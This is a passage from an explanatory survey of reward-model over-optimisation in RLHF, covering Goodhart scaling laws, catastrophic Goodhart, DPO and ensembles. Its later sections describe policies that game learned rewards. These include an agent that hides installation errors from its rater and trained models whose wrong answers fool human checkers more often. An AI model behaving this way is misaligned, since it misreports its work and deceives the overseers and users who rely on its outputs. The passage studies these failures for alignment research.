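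Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined test pairs in more detail, using 14 public reward models and mathematics problems, where the true standard is a correct answer. For each model, they measured over-optimisation as the gap between its scores and actual correctness while best-of-n sampling increased to 1,024 draws. They tried 16 benchmark designs and calculated r², the share of the variation in over-optimisation that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores accounts for.

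With pairs like those in the maths part of RewardBench, a popular benchmark, r² was 0.03. People wrote the correct solutions in these pairs, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the incorrect ones were longer, so a reward model could score well just by favouring short text. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and took the incorrect ones from a variety of models, r² rose to 0.82. Comparing three correct solutions with three incorrect ones, all from varied models, raised it to 0.94. The variety mattered, because comparing the correct solution with one incorrect solution in three different styles gave only 0.21, while comparing it with three incorrect solutions from different models gave 0.92.

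With 14 reward models and 16 designs, the best figures are probably partly due to luck. The design that best predicted over-optimisation wasn't the best at predicting results under PPO. Kim and colleagues also tested one of their better designs on code and safety, with nine reward models. It predicted best-of-n results better than the existing benchmarks did, although for safety only the rank order was informative.

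Newer benchmarks for reward models are harder. Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench, according to an abstract that calls the new benchmark *RewardEval*. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *RewardBench 2* that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought matching progress in how useful they are for training.

### High-scoring solutions that taught less mathematics

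Developers also use reward scores to choose training data. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model. They took about 34,000 problems that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts and prepared four sets of solutions. They trained a copy of the model on each set and measured each copy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

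| Source of the solutions | Mean reward score | Accuracy after dynamic fine-tuning | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from scratch | 1.88 | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| An existing dataset, NuminaMath | 1.78 | 31.3% | 16.7% |
| The small model, revised by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| The small model | 1.47 | 37.1% | 22.7% |

After dynamic fine-tuning, the accuracies rank in exactly the reverse order of the scores. Qian and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. The small model's own solutions were the most predictable to it and GPT-5.2's were the least, so it had to adapt more when learning from GPT-5.2. To test this, they asked larger models to correct the small model's solutions while keeping its style. Corrections by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model received the lowest reward score of all, 1.37, and led to the highest accuracy, 39.1%. Corrections by GPT-5.2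 under the same instruction scored 1.81 and led to 38.2% accuracy. A high score therefore does no harm in itself, but it is a poor guide to how much the small model will learn.

The paradox depends partly on the training method and the choice of reward model. Dynamic fine-tuning gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which puts unfamiliar solutions at a disadvantage. With ordinary fine-tuning, the highest-scoring set led to slightly better results than the others. Two other reward models also ranked the small model's own solutions near the bottom, but one of them ranked GPT-5.2's from-scratch solutions fifth out of six, which is consistent with their poor result under dynamic fine-tuning.

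Qian and colleagues report similar patterns for three other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. All the evidence comes from small models and mathematics, and they leave open whether the results hold for larger models or other subjects. They call the reward score "perceived quality", although no person judged the solutions. GPT-5.2's solutions may well be better for a human reader. The experiment shows that how good a solution is as an answer is a poor guide to how well it teaches a particular small model.

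### Removing a known bias

The simplest way to correct for length is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. ODIN, a 2024 method, instead trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that is kept as unrelated to length as possible. Policy training uses only the second.

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They average its internal activations over padded answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and rescale the result to get a direction p that represents padding. Before the model calculates a score, they remove the part of the activations h that lies along this direction:

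new h = h − (p · h) p

The correction cut the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths questions, accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging but failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not make the models agree less with wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with right ones, or causing some other loss. The rubric-based model in *From Constitutions to Control* allows a more direct remedy, since its developers can forbid a positive weight on sycophancy. This constraint made the model less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

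Mannering and colleagues adjusted image scores according to each face's predicted attractiveness. For one generator, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not test whether the adjusted scores follow image quality more closely.

Suppressing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that optimisation then shifts to whichever biases remain. It cites work that found that biases toward length and sycophancy overlap inside reward models, and that a policy optimised to exploit one also showed more of the other.

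Each of these methods requires someone to name a feature and decide that it should count for less. That decision can't be made from the ratings alone. In the regression example, raters who wrongly give length a weight of 0.2 produce exactly the same data as raters who are right to give it that weight. Fein and colleagues could tell the difference because they had an answer key, and Mannering and colleagues could because they compared photographs of similar fidelity.

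If every rater misses an error, such as a wrong formula in a long answer, there is no identifiable feature to correct for. A reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will give that answer the same score as a corrected version, even after the effects of length, confidence and flattery are removed.

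## What happens when a model is optimised against a learned reward?

A reward model can predict raters' choices well on the outputs they compared and still become a poor guide once a policy trains on its scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. In RLHF, the regularity is the link between an output's score and its quality. Training favours the highest-scoring outputs, including those whose scores don't reflect their quality.

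Lambert distinguishes the resulting over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what the developer wanted.

### An experiment with a model in place of raters

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive, because the effects are small and researchers need judgements at many points during optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. Its scores, called the gold reward, defined which outputs counted as better. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always in favour of the one with the higher gold score.

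The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They shifted both scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

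One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Out of a hundred, it was a confused sentence about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Results vary widely for a single prompt, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves. As optimisation continues, the average proxy score keeps rising, while the average gold score rises, flattens and, for most of the smaller proxies, falls.

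### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are fitted numbers that depend on the method and the reward model, and log is the natural logarithm. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and b measures how strongly the errors limit it later.

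The best-of-n curve has a slope of a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold score returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of draws. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so distances translate directly into draws. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives:

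| Draws (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The first hundred draws give 94% of the possible gain, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak, so stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws per prompt, which no developer would attempt.

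For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b log d − b. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a value of b × e^(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at d = 2.7. Reducing b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5. Because b is in the exponent, a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

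Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, since the researchers chose it after seeing results up to 1,000 draws and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

KL values are not comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach a similar result, about ten times as much according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*. A policy can increase its divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

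### Reward-model size, data, policy size and the penalty

With larger proxy reward models, gold scores were higher and declined more gently. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, and b fell as the reward model grew.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. All of these reward models learned from the same error-free labels, which may be why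 loss was more informative here than accuracy is for public reward models with different biases.

A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy faster than one with 1.2 billion, although the researchers had expected it to. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

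Lambert calls the KL penalty developers' main tool against over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. With the penalty, the policy settled closer to its starting point, and its gold score there was no better than an unpenalised run's at the same distance. The penalised runs had higher proxy scores at that distance, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. The researchers set the penalty to zero in their other experiments and warned that the finding could depend on their training settings.

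Early stopping is still useful to a developer who has no gold model and can't see the peak. But the experiment casts doubt on whether a penalty also steers the policy towards better outputs.

### Why selection favours errors

Suppose an output's proxy score is its true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both average zero. An output can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and the top-scoring outputs usually owe their place to some of each. If X and Z are normally distributed, the average true reward of outputs with a proxy score of s is

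s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts X from X + Z. This slope is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Since X and Z are independent, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z).

If both variances are 1, half of a high score is error on average. The best of 100 outputs has an average proxy score of about 3.5 and an average true reward of about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The proxy's overestimate grows from about 1.8 to 2.7, but the outputs still get better.

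If the error is independent and normal, the gold score should rise by less than the proxy score but never fall, because the fraction is always positive. The gold scores in the experiment did fall, so something else must have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length keeps giving higher scores to longer outputs, even at lengths where more text no longer helps. The researchers did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

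Optimising against a proxy can lower true reward even when the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but for mediocre ones, with a true reward between −1 and 1, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2.

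In this example, the average true reward is about 0.74 for outputs with a proxy score of at least 1, but only about 0.34 for those scoring at least 3. Outputs that are truly that good are so rare that about 97% of those scoring above 3 are mediocre ones whose scores are inflated by error. Kwa and colleagues say that the average tends to zero as the threshold rises further. The average does fall at first, but a direct calculation suggests that it eventually climbs back towards 1, the highest true reward a mediocre output can have.

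### Heavy-tailed errors

Over-optimisation can also happen when error and true reward are independent, if the error is sometimes enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

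Their proof uses a policy that behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally produces an output with a huge score. Pick a threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average score, because each such output is worth more than t. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. When t is 1,000, the new policy scores above t in 1% of its outputs, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. When t is a million, it scores above t in one output in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003. If the starting probability were e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence would stay close to 10 however high t was, because outputs scoring above t would be much rarer under the starting policy.

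The KL penalty for the heavy-tailed policy is very small. As long as true reward has no such extremes, that policy is hardly better than the starting one, because nearly all of its outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and there is no upper limit on how good outputs can be, loosening the penalty raises true reward without limit.

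Researchers tested two open reward models to see which case applies. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. One test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but a policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and an average score only 0.03 higher.

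If the proxy's error had light tails, the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment is unexplained unless that error was related to true reward. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, suggesting that features that increase the error may also make an output worse. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would have found extreme scores.

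The theorem may matter more for rewards that don't come from a model of human preferences. For example, a trading agent rewarded with its profits has a heavy-tailed reward from the start. Capping the reward would remove the extremes, but it would then penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### What the gold model leaves out

Because the gold model stands in for the raters, Gao and colleagues' curves measure only reward-model error. They show how far a proxy can depart from the judgements it was trained to predict, but not whether those judgements were right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of rater error.

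The riddle is a small example of the same limit. The best of 30,000 answers, which described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", had a gold score of 0.55, against 0.48 for the sponge. The longer search had found a better answer by the experiment's standard, though most people who know the riddle would disagree.

If rater error does more damage as optimisation proceeds, true quality peaks before the gold score does. Suppose that, on the earlier curve d(1 − 0.2d), rater error lowers the true quality of the selected outputs by a further 0.05d². True quality is then d(1 − 0.25d), which peaks at d = 2, or about 150 draws, while the gold score keeps rising until 1,400 draws. The 0.05 is invented, and the experiment can't be used to estimate the real figure because it treats the gold model as right by definition. The experiment also gives no reason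 to think that rater error shrinks during optimisation.

The design may also understate reward-model error. The gold and proxy models all used GPT-3's architecture, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models may be substantially correlated. A proxy could share mistakes with the gold model that people would not make.

Lambert describes a practical check for reward-model error from Anthropic's work in 2022. Researchers split a set of real human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. This check can't reveal rater error, because both halves came from the same raters and contain the same mistakes.

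### Optimising preferences directly

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven settings of β, the number that controls how far the policy moves. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

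Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose limits on divergence, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and the quadratic in d they had used for best-of-n both fitted the win rates well, so the data don't show which is right.

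Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the recorded comparisons leave too much undecided. DPO's loss depends only on the outputs in those comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same as before training. A policy can meet this condition by dividing its answers between A and B, or while almost always answering C, which no rater has seen. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the preference data.

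Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but did not stop the decline. A developer could not detect the decline by checking how well the policy's implied scores predicted the comparisons, because that accuracy had no clear relationship with win rates among models of the same size. The experiments used small models and a single language model as the judge, though the researchers saw similar trends with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dataset of assistant conversations. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) continues the theoretical work on the problem. A guarantee for a method that learns from comparisons can't cover mistakes the raters made in those comparisons.

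### How far the data allow a policy to move

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that, under simplified assumptions, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

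where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among outputs and p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

The number of comparisons limits how much any method can improve on a typical output. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which a share p are relevant. The data doesn't distinguish between outputs that nobody compared, so even a perfect method can only pick the best of the relevant outputs that were compared. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N outputs is on average at most σ√(2 log N) better than a typical one.

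Logarithms grow slowly, and their square roots grow even more slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling by about 21% and the KL divergence worth using by only 4.6.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. The tests couldn't separate the first two forms for that proxy, but they favoured √(log M) for the two larger ones.

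The pattern also held when the researchers reversed about a third of the labels at random. This noise was unlike a bias that raters share. The experiments did not include human preferences or a trained policy.

The formula suggests that developers limit the KL divergence to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But the formula is an upper bound and does not itself predict a decline. In the theory, a policy with an ideal proxy neither gains nor loses by moving beyond this limit. Real proxies are not ideal, and the earlier experiments suggest that optimising against them beyond the limit can do harm.

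Developers can limit a model's KL divergence from its starting point with a penalty, a hard cap or a change to the training algorithm. Lambert lists constrained RLHF (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) among the alternatives. A limit works only if a small divergence can't do much harm, which isn't true when the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think a hard cap would probably leave the true reward close to where it started. They add that measuring divergence over the situations a policy reaches, instead of over its actions, has the same weakness.

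### Fresh feedback in rounds

Instead of limiting how far the policy moves, a developer can collect new comparisons as it moves and train a new reward model on them. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent stopped playing endless rallies when they did this. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for language models. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each starts afresh on the same curve, the total gold score is

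k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

so the rounds add b × d × log k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, one round reaches 1.36 and four rounds would reach about 3.2.

That is probably too optimistic. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It also uses the formula at short distances, where it is least reliable, and it implies that enough rounds would produce an arbitrarily high score. Gao and colleagues say that the calculation can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

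*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF, again using a gold model in place of raters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it gives up some flexibility because the policy can't build on what it learned in the previous round.

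New rounds of human rating cover the kinds of output that the policy now produces. They reduce the reward model's error where it matters most but do not correct the raters' errors.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. Developers can use it conservatively, for instance by giving each output the lowest score that any member assigns. An output then gets a high score only if every member scores it highly. If each of five reward models had an independent 10% chance of badly overrating a particular output, the chance that all five would do so would be 1 in 100,000.

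*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the idea with a synthetic gold model. Using an ensemble conservatively eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, it usually did better than a single reward model, but eliminating over-optimisation also required a suitable KL penalty. The penalty was therefore more useful here than as early stopping alone, though the reward was also different.

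Running an ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by sharing one language model among all the members and giving each its own small final layer. This probably makes the members less independent, because any feature the shared model fails to represent is missing for all of them. The paper also cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles are more effective when their members are pretrained separately from different random starting points, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning copies of one model.

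The reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons, even when they are pretrained separately. If most raters preferred a polished wrong answer to a correct one, every well-fitted model will score the wrong answer higher. Taking the lowest score for each answer will still rank the wrong one higher, and researchers could easily mistake the models' close agreement for evidence that the scores are right.

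## Does training on human approval teach a model to look right instead of being right?

A policy trained on human approval can earn more approval by giving better answers or by giving answers whose faults raters miss. In theory, training sometimes favours hiding the faults even when the policy could have done better work. Experiments with real people are harder to interpret. The best-known experiment found that training made wrong answers more convincing, but a later review of its code found flaws that probably exaggerated the effect.

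### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses agents whose raters can't see everything they do. For example, an agent may browse websites or run commands in the background while the rater sees only a log. In the paper's model, the rater considers what the agent could have done to produce the log. The log's perceived quality is the average quality of those possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

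The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly. Reward-model error is therefore zero, and training favours whichever policy has the highest average perceived quality. For anything the policy does, the rater may judge it too kindly or too harshly:

overestimation = perceived quality − true quality, or 0 if that is negative

underestimation = true quality − perceived quality, or 0 if that is negative

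Averaged over everything a policy does, these give

perceived quality − true quality = overestimation − underestimation

If the truly best policy would not get the highest rating from raters, and the policy that would is not truly best, then moving from the first to the second raises perceived quality and lowers true quality. This increases the left side of the equation, so the right side must also increase, which requires overestimation to rise, underestimation to fall, or both.

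Lang and colleagues describe two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification, and define both by comparison with the policy that has the highest true quality. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than that best policy and its perceived quality is higher. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than the best policy but its true quality is lower. Keeping raters informed is usually good, but a policy can give up too much true quality to do it. Their example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan what to do next.

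Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. The theorem also applies to DPO, since DPO learns from the same choices. But it doesn't estimate how large either failure will be, and it doesn't apply when the highest-rated policy is also the best one.

### An installer that hides its errors

The paper's simplest example is an agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA with the ordinary command, which logs success or failure, or add an option that discards error messages. A successful installation logs the same message either way, so the rater sees a difference only when installation fails.

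A failure that appears in the log counts as −5. A hidden failure counts as −(5 + r), where r is how much the rater would mind the concealment. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed. It would look the same if the agent had stopped after the drivers, which counts as 0. If the rater thinks there is a probability h that the agent hid a failure, the log's perceived quality is −h(5 + r). Hiding the failure therefore earns a better rating than reporting it when

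h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding a failure earns a higher rating than reporting it unless the rater is more than 83% sure that something is wrong. If the rater is 50% sure, a hidden failure looks like −3, though its true value is −6, and a reported failure looks like −5. If half of all attempts fail, hiding failures raises average perceived quality by 1 and lowers average true quality by 0.5. The average overestimation is 1.5, which matches Lang and colleagues' simulation. When they varied the penalty and the rater's suspicion, the trained agent switched between hiding and reporting exactly where the formula predicts.

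The more raters mind concealment, the less they need to suspect it for honesty to be rewarded more than hiding. With r = 20, a suspicion of 20% is enough. If raters don't mind concealment at all, hiding is rewarded more whenever they have any doubt about what happened.

More suspicion from the rater does not always help, though. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, but the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The rater then values stopping at −5.4. Training teaches the agent to attempt the installation visibly, even though it usually fails, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a silent log, even when nothing has been hidden.

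### Paying to be seen

In a companion example, the agent has installed Python and can go on to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default command reports errors but says nothing when it succeeds. A second command prints a long log of its success, which the rater would rather not see. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. Suppose that the long log costs 1 and that half of the attempts succeed. The rater who sees no message about NumPy may trust that it installed quietly, or may think the agent skipped it. The perceived values depend on how much the rater trusts the silence:

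| What the agent does | True value | Perceived value with 10% trust | Perceived value with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The agent should install quietly. When the rater's trust is below 30%, training on their feedback leads the agent to print the long log instead, and above 30% it leads the agent to skip the installation. Installing quietly never looks best to the rater, whatever their level of trust, because skipping looks the same as a quiet success and carries no risk of an error message.

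All of this assumes that the rater's beliefs stay the same while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved would give it the right average rating even without seeing anything it did. A real rater who caught the installer hiding errors would put less trust in logs that show no errors. But raters can adjust only after they discover the trick, and they have little evidence of it when it works.

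### Why the ratings don't reveal which lesson the model learned

If developers knew what each rater had seen and believed, they could try to work backwards from the rater's choices to what the rater actually values. Lang and colleagues show that this is possible in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example. A successful CUDA installation produces the same message whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. Suppose that raters who see this message are 90% sure that error messages were on. Their choices then reveal only the average

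0.9 × (value with error messages on) + 0.1 × (value with error messages off)

If that average is 10, both values could be 10. But the values could also be 0 with error messages on and 100 with them off, and a policy trained on this second set would always switch error messages off. More comparisons would not show which set is correct, because both predict the same votes.

The researchers also ran four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy. Accounting for what the rater could see led to the best policy in three of them. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not determine the values in that simulation either.

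The same problem affects ordinary question answering. Suppose one reward model scores an answer by whether it is correct, and another by whether a rater would believe it is correct. Their scores differ only when raters are wrong, and in those cases the second model fits the ratings better.

For example, suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and get 50 wrong, and the training method allows for a 5% chance that any verdict is a slip. On each of those 50 answers, the belief-predicting model gives the recorded verdict a probability of 95%, while the truth-predicting model gives it 5%, which is 19 times lower. Across all 50, the belief-predicting model fits the verdicts better by a factor of 19^50, or about 10^64.

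If the developer could remove those 50 verdicts, the two models would fit equally well. A real reward model would then learn whichever pattern its network picks up more easily. Testing it on held-out comparisons wouldn't show which one it had learned if raters were right about those too. The developer needs cases where raters are wrong and someone else knows the right answer.

Another approach is to ask the AI system about whatever the rater can't see. The system would have to report what it has detected instead of what the rater expects to hear, which raises the same identification problem. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved.

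### Approved answers and correct answers

To tell whether training makes a policy more correct or only more convincing, researchers need to measure both approval and correctness. The table below uses made-up numbers for 100 answers from a policy before training and 100 after. Half of the answers in each set are correct.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 30 before, 30 after | 20 before, 32 after |
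| Rater rejects | 20 before, 20 after | 30 before, 18 after |

Approval rises from 50% to 62%, although the policy is no more accurate. An approved wrong answer is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve:

false-positive rate = approved wrong answers / all wrong answers

Here it rises from 40% (20/50) to 64% (32/50). The chance that an approved answer is wrong is a separate measure, which rises from 40% (20/50) to about 52% (32/62).

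If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the average overestimation from the theory is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, and the average underestimation is the share that are correct but rejected. Even if accuracy doesn't change, approval can rise because raters recognise more of the correct answers, for instance because the policy has learned to explain them clearly. That would be an improvement. A rise in approval therefore isn't evidence that a policy has learned to mislead unless the false-positive rate rises too.

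### Testing convincing answers on real raters

Wen and colleagues measured all of this in the study that gave raters three minutes for each question about a long passage, and they also tested programming. Most earlier experiments on misleading models had deliberately induced the behaviour by instructing a model to deceive, training it on bad examples or designing a reward to encourage it. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether misleading answers would appear without such encouragement.

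The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset. The policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The team used PPO to train two versions, one with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

For programming, the team used problems from a benchmark called APPS and a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder. The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it designed a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot, raters had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest benchmark tests for its problem. To count as correct, a program had to pass all the tests for its problem, about 34 on average. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and raters'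 verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

Human raters then judged answers from the policy before and after training, without knowing which was which. The team hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students, and 10 students with Python experience. The readers could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. An answer counted as approved if the rater was at least 75% confident that it was correct.

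| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts by raters | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

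Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The headline increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming are percentage-point rises in the false-positive rate. After the training on judged arguments, readers misjudged a choice between two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it gets wrong don't distort the comparison. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions in each setting, so each increase has a standard error of roughly 7 points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the programming result is less secure because it comes from only ten programmers. Nine of the ten made more mistakes after the policy was trained (p = 0.049), as did 71% and 76% of the readers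 in the two reading versions (p = 0.003 for each).

Raters spent at least as much time checking the model's work after it was trained as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before it (558 seconds against 540).

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

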